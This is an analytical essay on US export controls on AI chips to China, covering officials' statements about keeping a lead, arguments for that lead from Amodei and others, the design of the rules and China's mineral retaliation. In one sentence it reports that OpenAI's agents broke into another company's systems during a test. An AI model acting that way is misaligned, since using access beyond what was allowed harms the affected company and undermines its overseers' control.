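Sullivan gave the other justification on 16 September 2022, at a technology summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Much of the speech was about domestic spending, including $52 billion for American chipmaking (Boston Global Forum, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and said leadership in each was a national security imperative.

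He said Washington's export controls had long followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He thought this no longer suited the times, and that in technologies as fundamental as advanced logic and memory chips, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

A generation is one step in chip manufacturing. For decades, a new one came about every two years and roughly doubled the number of transistors on a given area. Under a sliding scale, which officials called "n minus 2", China could buy equipment for the eighth generation when the best factories reached the tenth, and for the ninth when they reached the eleventh. This allowed China's industry to advance as fast as everyone else's while always staying some years behind.

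In practice the gap shrank. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that China's chip manufacturing had been seven to ten years behind in 1986 and was now two years behind or less.

The effect of abandoning the sliding scale grows over time. Suppose each generation doubles a chip's performance. Under a sliding scale that keeps the buyer two generations behind, the buyer always has a quarter of the best available performance (1/2²). If the seller freezes the limit instead, after five more generations the buyer is seven behind and has 1/128 (1/2⁷). The buyer could exceed that limit only by learning to make better chips itself. The case for selling China older American chips, which gained support in 2025, partly revives the sliding scale.

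In the ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra defended the change by saying that "n minus 2" became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival preparing to fight it. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, which had not aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. This is a fair defence, but it cannot have reassured Beijing, since Chhabra was comparing China to the Soviet Union after Biden had promised not to seek a new Cold War.

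Chhabra also recalled that in 2022 policymakers were paying close attention to language models, but the easiest point for people to understand was that weapons designers use such chips to model nuclear explosions. He said this was true, but not happening on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that such direct uses accounted for perhaps 2% of the chips at most. Chhabra had no obvious reason to undercut the official justification, so his account is good evidence that BIS's stated reasons were incomplete. It does not make them false, since Chhabra thinks AI itself will be a military asset, and BIS had listed military AI among its concerns.

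Sullivan's two speeches are compatible, because the "small yard" limits how many technologies Washington protects, while "as large of a lead as possible" describes how far ahead it wants to be in each. But the combined policy is less modest than the Brookings speech implied, because the yard contains the chips that so much other technology depends on.

The Trump administration stated its aims less modestly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, comes closer than any other major American policy document to confirming China's charge that the United States seeks permanent AI superiority. It opens with a statement in which Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan treats keeping advanced compute from adversaries as a matter of both geostrategic competition and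 national security, two motives that Yellen had tried to keep separate.

Yet the administration did not act as if dominance came before every other goal. A week before the plan came out, it had promised to license Nvidia's H20 for China. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* objected that such sales would waste a chance "to extend American AI dominance". By December 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Washington still had to choose between trading the controls away in deals with China and enforcing them strictly. Such deals are hard to reconcile with either a strict safeguard or a maximal lead.

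### Why a lead might be worth having

The simplest reason is military. A country that is ahead in AI can sooner find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks and repair its own. Chhabra gave the example of the 2017 hack of Equifax, a credit agency that lost the personal data of about 147 million Americans. He cited Anthropic's estimate that in 2025, with models much weaker than today's, having an AI model repeat the hack would cost under 50 cents, and trying the same attack around the world might cost less than $10,000.

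This kind of argument supports having a lead, but not necessarily a large one, since militaries routinely live with modest gaps. A very large lead becomes important only if AI also speeds up technological progress, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued it would in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and soon afterwards to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Such systems would then accelerate the rest of science and engineering, including weapons development.

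The technological gap between two countries is roughly the lead in time multiplied by the pace of progress. If AI produces in one year what would take ten at the ordinary pace, a two-year lead amounts to twenty years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner compared such a gap to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when forces with technology decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army in a few weeks and lost very few soldiers.

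He also thought it mattered who won, because an authoritarian government with superintelligence might never fall. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could refuse to obey, and a machine army would remove that check. This is an argument against any dictator having such a lead, but foreigners would also have reason to fear a democracy's lead. They do not vote in American elections, and American institutions restrain the government far less abroad than at home.

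Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied similar reasoning to chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He rejected the common view that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had proved the controls a failure by coming close to American models at a lower cost. He expected companies to need millions of chips to build AI better than almost all humans at almost everything, perhaps by 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Amodei added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

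Chips have this role in the argument because governments can control them. Talent and ideas cross borders easily, and China has plenty of electricity. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Aschenbrenner put more weight on protecting AI companies' secrets from spies, because he thought China could make enough 7-nanometre chips to stay competitive.

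*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. Harithas did not think this threefold lead was decisive, because China could concentrate its chips to equip a single laboratory as well as any American one. Leading developers were then training models on about 100,000 chips, a number China could match. The controls would start to shut China out only when training a single model required millions.

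Harithas also made the most dramatic case for a lead. He wrote that the controls and American investment together aim to push China back "as far as possible", and that strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work) will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". That is very close to the permanent superiority Beijing suspects the US of seeking. But he did not name any of these planners, so the passage is better evidence of how people in Washington talked than of government policy.

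### Buying time for safety

A newer argument for the lead is that American companies could use the extra time to make AI safe. Amodei has long worried that competition pushes developers to cut corners. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that this fear was compatible with export controls, because evenly matched rivals would be the least able to slow down. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, he proposed a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

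If American companies are twelve months ahead, they can spend up to twelve more months on testing and safeguards before Chinese developers catch up. Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He warned that during a longer slowdown, projects tied to the Communist Party would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* described this as an echo of the Biden years.

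Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November. It proposes five principles for legislation, such as outside testing and a waiting period before a stronger model helps to build the next one. These principles apply to AI companies, not to China. Amodei also wants Washington to keep its export controls in place while pursuing coordination with China on safety. He welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

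Amodei asked Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei endorsed: the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China; and the Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling. Amodei also thought the American lead was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The safety argument therefore does not strictly need tighter controls, though they would add to that lead.

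Critics have disputed several steps in this argument. Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control of AI, and that American companies had hardly been careful themselves. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked what the lead was supposed to be in, how large it had to be and how long it had to last. A country whose AI models score better on tests still needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard's most serious point was that the lead could bring on the danger it was meant to prevent. If Beijing believed that the lead was about to become permanent, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American data centres while it still could.

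The safety argument also has a gap within the United States. A lead over China gives American companies time for caution, but competition with each other gives them a reason to use that time to advance faster instead. Amodei proposes legislation that binds all of them. Without it, a larger lead might not make the companies any more cautious, in which case the controls would have harmed China without the safety benefit meant to justify them.

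China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This was a careless reading of American policy, since Amodei runs a private company. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump denounced calls for a slowdown two days after the essay appeared, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Trump and Amodei disagreed about slowing down, but both wanted the US to stay ahead of China.

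Stan also quotes two more careful Chinese objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, noted that Amodei wants China to cooperate on slowing AI but also wants to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about Anthropic's estimates of the danger, but it does not refute the argument, which Aschenbrenner and Harithas made in similar form without selling AI models. Amodei has said that export controls are not a way to avoid competing with China.

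### Does wanting a lead mean wanting permanent superiority?

The word "lead" covers aims that should worry China to very different degrees. A temporary lead is one that its holder expects to lose or needs only for a particular purpose. A maintained lead is one that its holder intends to renew for as long as it can. A decisive lead gives its holder what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A lead's size is separate from its duration. For example, American submarines have been quieter than Chinese ones for decades, but this has never allowed Washington to dictate to Beijing.

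| Who | Lead defended | Purpose or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Maintained | "As large as possible" in foundational technologies; no end named |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Decisive | To be followed by an offer to China |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Temporary, perhaps becoming lasting | To prevent Chinese military dominance |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025 | Competitive strength without a decisive lead | Rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance |
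| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Maintained | "Unchallenged" dominance; no end named |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Maintained | 12 to 24 months ahead |
| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Maintained | To be spent partly on safety |

Yellen in her speech and Sullivan in his at Brookings defended keeping particular technology out of an adversary's armed forces. The table omits both speeches because neither contains a call for a lead over China as such.

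Aschenbrenner went furthest, but he did not want the contest to end in conquest. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wrote, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He thought China would agree because it would have no better option. That lack of options also weakens the offer, because China could no longer stop the United States from breaking its promises.

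Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed with Aschenbrenner about how powerful AI could become but drew a nearly opposite conclusion about how to pursue it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country tried to build a system that could dominate its rivals, they would spy on the project, then sabotage it, and if necessary bomb its data centres. It argues that this threat could deter everyone from trying, much as nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. The paper still calls for the United States to track its chips and stop smuggling, chiefly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, and to make more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan. It shows that someone can support strict chip controls while opposing a bid for dominance.

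Anthropic's May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028 at least gave a figure for the lead the company wanted. In an ordinary industry, a rival one or two years behind is still a serious competitor. The company also assumes that the lead needs constant defence. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company called for tighter controls because Chinese developers were catching up through distillation.

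Chhabra comes closest to arguing for a temporary lead. He saw almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips, and wanted the United States to keep its advantage until then. But he also expected AI to become transformative within about three years. If he was right about both, China would catch up in chips only after the US advantage had mattered most.

The distinction between a temporary and a decisive lead depends heavily on how AI develops. In January 2025, Amodei raised the possibility that, because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". By September 2026 he was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If that continues, a country could turn a one-year lead into lasting superiority without planning to. If progress levels off, or if followers can keep copying leaders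 cheaply, even a lead that Washington works hard to maintain will remain an ordinary commercial and military advantage.

American advocates of the controls describe the mechanism themselves, so Beijing could be alarmed by it without misreading anyone. Beijing's charge that the United States seeks lasting superiority fits Sullivan's 2022 speech and the Action Plan fairly well. Although they expressed no wish to impose America's will on China, they did not specify how large an American lead would be enough.

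## What the design of the rules reveals about American intent

American officials have described the controls both as a narrow military safeguard and as a way to keep the largest possible lead. The rules are better evidence of intent than these statements because exporters have to obey them. A provision is strong evidence of motive if a government seeking dominance would have been much more likely, or much less likely, to write it than one seeking only security. If both would have written it, it is weak evidence.

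"Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains when this kind of inference works. A state that wants only security can show it by buying arms that are useless for attack, such as fixed fortifications, as long as such arms exist and look different from offensive ones. Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states, which want to expand for other reasons. When defensive and offensive measures look alike, both kinds of state will often act the same way.

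Kot's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, applies this reasoning to technology. It finds that Washington cannot be sure whether a Chinese buyer will put a chip to civilian or military use, while Beijing cannot be sure whether an export control is meant to protect American technology or to cripple Chinese industry. The American uncertainty adds to the Chinese one, because a government that cannot identify the dangerous buyers has a genuine reason to restrict them all, which looks like containment to Beijing.

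### Telling civilian buyers from military ones

Washington once thought it could separate civilian from military use. In 1996 it let American companies sell computers to civilian buyers in China without a licence up to a speed of 7,000 on the measure then in use, but to military buyers only up to 2,000. In a 2007 rule, the United States stated that it would approve exports for civilian use and generally deny those that made a direct and significant contribution to China's military. Kot reports that as late as 2020, about 98% of American exports to China in the controlled categories went without a licence.

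Kot attributes the change to two developments in China. The state tightened its hold on private companies, and Xi pushed the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, a policy called military-civil fusion. Washington at first blacklisted companies one at a time. The number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. But a blacklisted company can reappear under another name, and its military ties are hard to prove. The Pentagon took the phone maker Xiaomi off a separate list of military companies after Xiaomi sued, and some analysts guessed that officials had evidence they did not want to disclose in court. With a country-wide rule, officials do not have to prove anything about a particular buyer.

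AI makes the problem worse. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, which makes it hard to tell why another state is building them. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so the army could use a model trained by a company with no military contracts. Checking the company that bought the chips would not prevent this. That is a good reason to think a government worried only about security would have written a country-wide rule.

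Still, the mixing of civilian and military industry cannot be the whole explanation. Kot cites research finding that the two are even more entangled in the United States than in China. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* adds that it is American AI companies that have openly become partners of their country's military. The mixing in China alarms Washington because it already sees China as a possible enemy. Kot concedes that this hostility might be causing both the controls and the belief that Chinese civilian buyers can't be distinguished from military ones. From the Korean War until 1971, the United States embargoed trade with China without trying to separate the two.

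The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 undermines the argument further. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the controls on military users, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a list of the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. These checks make sense only if someone can tell a civilian user from a military one. If officials can do that for the H200, they can do it for Blackwell, Nvidia's more powerful generation, which they still bar from sale to anyone in China. Defenders could reply that the checks are imperfect and that Washington can accept more risk with a weaker chip. That is a fair reply, but it justifies treating the two chips differently because of the capability China would gain, not because of who the buyer is.

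The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever its data centre is. Without this provision, any Chinese company could buy through a foreign subsidiary, so either containment or security would be a reason to include it. But under the January rule, a Chinese retailer can seek case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while BIS will presume denial if the same retailer wants them in Frankfurt. Neither motive explains this difference. Officials write these rules piecemeal, so an observer who treats every clause as part of a plan will infer intentions that the officials did not have.

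### Stopping China from making its own

The controls on chipmaking tools are harder to describe as keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons, because the chips made with those tools would be Chinese. BIS has said its October 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 measures as designed to "further impair" China's ability to manufacture them.

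A government concerned only with security would also have a reason for this. A ban on selling chips achieves little if China can make equivalent ones, and Washington could not control who received them. Kot quotes the export-control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who wrote that the US government saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". According to Triolo, Wolf, a former senior BIS official, has also said the controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

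Wolf could be right on both points. But if the ability to make the chips is itself the threat, nothing China does with them could satisfy Washington. A Chinese official could therefore accept that the motive was security and still conclude that the United States wanted to keep China from ever making the chips.

Washington's choice of threshold supports the same reading. Three weeks before the first rule, Rhodium Group's *Running Target* concluded from press leaks and Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" speech that the White House wanted to freeze China at 14 nanometres. SMIC could already make such chips, and the controls Washington shared with other governments were aimed at 5 nanometres and below. Triolo says nobody in the industry considered 14- or 16-nanometre chips advanced by then. However, Nvidia's A100, the best AI chip China could buy before the controls, was a 7-nanometre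 design. To stop China from copying it with some margin, a government would have had to set the threshold at somewhat less advanced chips.

Washington's controls still let Chinese factories buy most of the tools for making mature chips, the older kind used in cars and household appliances. Rhodium Group warned that the restrictions would spill over into this older production because many components serve both old and new chipmaking. Still, a government trying to hold back the whole Chinese economy would hardly have spared the chips that most of Chinese industry uses.

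Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have them made abroad. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for another designer turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. The November 2026 rule tightened the screening of designers, and Holland & Knight notes that companies from Israel cannot qualify for automatic approval and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. This is what one would expect from officials worried about front companies, since inconveniencing an ally's chip industry does nothing to contain China.

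### A succession of tighter rules

Chinese officials see each new rule as further proof that the "small yard" keeps growing, while American officials say they are closing loopholes. One way to judge between them is to check whether an update restored an earlier limit or added a new one.

The October 2023 update mostly restored an earlier restriction by covering the A800, Nvidia's modified version of a chip that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meant to keep out of China. BIS also narrowed part of the first rule, replacing a broad control on products containing advanced chips with specific categories. It said it had given industry so little warning in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and tools. Officials would have wanted to prevent that whether they sought permanent AI superiority or had a more limited aim.

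In April 2025 Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip to China. The chip complied with the 2023 rules, but its fast memory made it well suited to running finished AI models, and Triolo points out that the controls originally targeted chips for training them. Washington had changed what it wanted to prevent, although it reversed the H20 decision three months later.

The rule on remote access restored a limit in one sense, since a rented H100 does the same calculations as one a company owns. But the owner of a data centre can monitor customers for misuse and cut them off, whereas a chip shipped to China is out of reach, so a government seeking security might have preferred to steer Chinese demand towards supervised data centres. BIS left room for this by reviewing licence applications case by case, though it did not promise to approve any.

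The remote-access rule does not by its terms cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported (The National Law Review, 2026). Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore still rent the latest chips in Virginia. That omission would fit a government that wanted to monitor Chinese AI better than one trying to deprive it of compute. But BIS may lack the legal power to go further, and American data-centre owners benefit from the business, so the gap is only modest evidence of limited aims.

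### What the exemptions leave out

Since October 2023, powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as those in high-end gaming computers, have had a lighter export procedure. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days for clearance. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems only if they are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, in the wording WilmerHale quotes.

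These exemptions count against the broadest Chinese charge, that the United States is trying to hold back China's technology industry as a whole. A government with that aim would not have exempted recommender systems, which earn the industry so much money and are central to the businesses of Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The exemptions do not support the narrow military account either. The remote-access exemption depends on the task rather than the user, and covers only ranking, filtering and suggesting. A hospital that wants to train a model to write medical reports therefore gets no exemption, although it is as civilian as a video app. Washington could defend this narrow scope by arguing that recommendation systems are harder to convert to military use than most other AI. But a government that wanted a lead in advanced AI, and did not mind China's online shops and video apps making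 money, could have written the same exemption.

### The arithmetic of permanence

None of the main rules has an expiry date or a condition China could meet to have it lifted. This is normal for export controls. Rules against selling missile parts have no end date either, and few people see them as a bid for supremacy. But the level of performance at which a missile part becomes dangerous stays roughly the same for decades, while AI chips improve so fast that the effect of a fixed limit changes every year.

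Suppose the best chip improves by a factor of *g* each year, and Washington caps exports to China at the level of today's best chip. After *t* years, the best chip will be *g*ᵗ times as powerful as the best one China may buy, and the gap keeps growing. If Washington instead allows the sale of any chip once it is *L* years old, the gap stays at *g*ᴸ.

Nvidia's recent chips give a value for *g*. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the B200 36,000 and the B300 54,000, according to The National Law Review. The B200 reached customers about two years after the H100, and the B300 about three years after. The best chip's TPP has therefore grown by roughly half each year, since √(36,000 / 15,800) and ∛(54,000 / 15,800) are both about 1.5.

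| Years from now | Gap with a ceiling fixed at today's best chip | Gap if China can buy chips 2 years old | Gap if China can buy chips 4 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 6 | 11 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 10 | 58 times | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |

The value of 1.5 may be too high. The B300's advantage over the B200 comes entirely from calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are less useful for training. The research group Epoch AI found that the performance of chips released since 2010 doubled about every 2.3 years, which makes *g* about 1.35. With a fixed ceiling, the gap would then be 20-fold after ten years, smaller but still growing.

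President Trump has suggested something closer to a sliding scale. In November 2026 he told Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips in "two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. That would put *L* at four or five, because the B200, an early Blackwell chip, is already about two years old. The best chip would be 5 to 8 times as powerful (1.5⁴ to 1.5⁵) by the time China could buy the B200. If Washington instead kept the ceiling of 21,000 TPP that it set in January 2026, the best chip would be about 9 times as powerful as the ceiling allows by late 2028 and 13 times a year later.

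Trump's proposal would therefore be a real loosening, but it would still leave China well behind. It also covered only one family of chips, so after selling Blackwell, Washington would have to decide again about its successor, and could refuse. Trump added the condition "if I were here", and his term ends in January 2029, between the two dates he gave. His remarks are also an uncertain guide to policy. A year earlier, two days after Nvidia announced that it would ship 260,000 Blackwells to South Korea, he said that the United States would let nobody else have the most advanced chips (Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*).

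Washington has raised its limit on the chips China can buy. In about two years, the best Nvidia data-centre chip it was willing to let China buy went from the H20 to the H200, nearly a sevenfold rise in total processing performance (TPP), while the best chip on the market improved two- or threefold. Anyone who had projected the 2023 limits forward would have predicted a much larger gap on paper between the two than the one that emerged.

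A buyer can match the total compute of stronger chips by buying more of the weaker ones, and the January rule limits this as well. Shipments of a given model to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. These conditions do not depend on who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, and it begins the rule by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Although the rule loosened the controls, it contains the clearest statement in any of the chip rules that the United States wants a lead.

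The arithmetic also assumes that China depends on imports. If Chinese companies can make chips better than the ceiling allows, the ceiling no longer constrains China, and the gap depends on how fast Chinese chips improve. If they improve by a factor of *h* each year, the gap changes by a factor of *g*/*h*, so it widens only while *h* is smaller than *g*. The controls on chipmaking tools hold *h* down. A limit on chip sales can delay China, but only the tool controls could make an American lead last, so Beijing has more reason to worry about them than about any decision on the H20 or H200.

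### How far the evidence should move an observer

A made-up example shows how much an observer can learn from controls like these. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the United States seeks dominance or only security. Suppose also that a dominance-seeker would impose the controls with probability 0.9 and a security-seeker with probability 0.7. After seeing the controls, the observer should believe in dominance with probability

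0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

The controls have barely changed the observer's belief that the government seeks dominance, because a government seeking only security would probably have imposed them too. A friendly statement changes that belief even less. If a dominance-seeker would make one with probability 0.8 and a security-seeker with probability 0.9, the belief falls only to about 0.53. Someone in Beijing listening to Yellen is in roughly this position.

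Suppose Washington made a sacrifice by limiting its own freedom to tighten the controls, instead of making a statement. If a state seeking dominance would do this with probability 0.1 and a state seeking security with probability 0.6, the estimated probability that Washington seeks dominance would fall from 0.56 to about 0.18. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) adds that the sacrifice in such a costly signal must be small enough for a trustworthy state to bear.

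If Washington has a real chance to accept such a limit and declines, the observer should become more confident that it seeks dominance. If a dominance-seeker would decline with probability 0.9 and a security-seeker with probability 0.4, belief in dominance would rise from 0.56 to about 0.74. In this example, the observer learns more from the refusal than from the controls. But the refusal is not conclusive, because a security-seeker may decline for a good reason. Glaser argues that restraint can expose a state to danger if its rival turns out to be aggressive, and American officials who fear Chinese military AI would say that this is their situation.

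The result depends heavily on the 0.7 probability that a security-seeker would restrict a whole country, which reflects the dispute over whether officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. If they could do so easily, that probability would be much lower. At 0.2, the same controls would raise belief that the United States seeks dominance to 0.82. At 0.7, five rules would raise it to about 0.78 if each were independent evidence as strong as the first. But a government that has decided on a limit will usually go on to close the loopholes in it, so the later rules are mostly consequences of one decision and add little new evidence.

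*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds by how the sender incurs the cost. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs at the outset. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing to account for the chips in its data centres. It can also incur costs up front that it may recover over time.

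The controls have cost American companies revenue. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, partly because of Chinese policy, and Quartz put China's former share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about a quarter. These losses are evidence against the charge of simple protectionism, since a government protecting its companies' profits would have let them sell. They don't show whether Washington sought security or dominance, because a government seeking either would accept them. Yellen's promise to keep the controls narrow came closer to constraining Washington, but it let Washington decide what counted as narrow.

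The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who was already 90% sure that the United States sought dominance would be 92% sure after seeing the controls. The costly limit that brought the neutral observer down to 18% would bring this observer down only to 66%, and a second, independent concession of the same kind would lower that to 24%.

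## Whether China acts as if it believes this reading

Chinese officials may accuse the United States of using chip controls to preserve its hegemony because they believe it. They may also find the charge useful in negotiations or for rallying the public.

Each explanation predicts different conduct. If officials believe that Washington wants to keep China behind for good, they should accept large sacrifices to end China's dependence on American technology, and continue to do so even when Washington offers to sell some of it. If the accusation is a bargaining tool, they should choose countermeasures they can reverse, time them to negotiations, and relax them after a deal. If the accusation is meant mainly for a domestic audience, the government should retaliate visibly when the public is angry, even if this does some harm to its interests abroad. A government can both fear containment and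 bargain over it, so the most useful evidence is conduct that one explanation predicts and another does not.

### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest leverage is its control of critical minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need to make powerful magnets.

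| Date | Scope | Immediate occasion | After the Busan truce of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | Stayed in force |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on dual-use goods for US military users; near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | US chip rule of the day before | Military ban stayed; China suspended the rest |
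| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | US tariffs | Stayed in force |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | US tariffs | Stayed in force |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, refining equipment and battery materials; control of some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Extension of the US Entity List to subsidiaries | Suspended |

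For nearly nine months after the first chip rule, MOFCOM put no new limits on minerals. China's main responses were the WTO complaint and a ban on Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure. MOFCOM then announced the gallium and germanium licences on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its limits on chipmaking tools and three days before Janet Yellen arrived in Beijing. The ministry cited national security, but it also classed the two metals as "advantageous resources", according to the International Energy Agency's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control*.

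Global Times (2023) reported that gallium exports rose more than fourfold in July as buyers stocked up, and that China exported no gallium or germanium in August. The ministry had approved the first licences by 21 September, according to Xinhua (2023). Beijing had shown that it could stop the trade and then let some of it resume, which looks like a warning from a government that expects to negotiate.

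The December 2024 measure was more openly retaliatory. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) singled out the United States and threatened anyone in any country who passed on the banned Chinese materials to American buyers.

China first restricted rare earths four months later, in response to tariffs, not chip rules. IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025) records that the ministry's formal notice cited national security and non-proliferation. But in the state-run China Daily, Cheng and Ma's *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs* (2025) presented the controls as part of a reply to Trump's "bullying" tariffs.

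The October 2025 controls had more to do with technology. On 29 September, BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. *China defends rare earth export controls*, published by the Gansu provincial government, reports MOFCOM's complaint that this change affected thousands of Chinese companies. The ministry also objected that the US had introduced a series of restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid.

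China borrowed heavily from American rules in its reply, which gave it comparable controls to bargain with. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), MOFCOM would have refused most exports for military use and reviewed case by case those for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found these thresholds almost identical to the American ones, although the BIS threshold for memory is 128 layers.

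Within a month, China suspended its October controls and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year in return, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The main US chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that Chinese officials wanted looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, but China settled without getting them.

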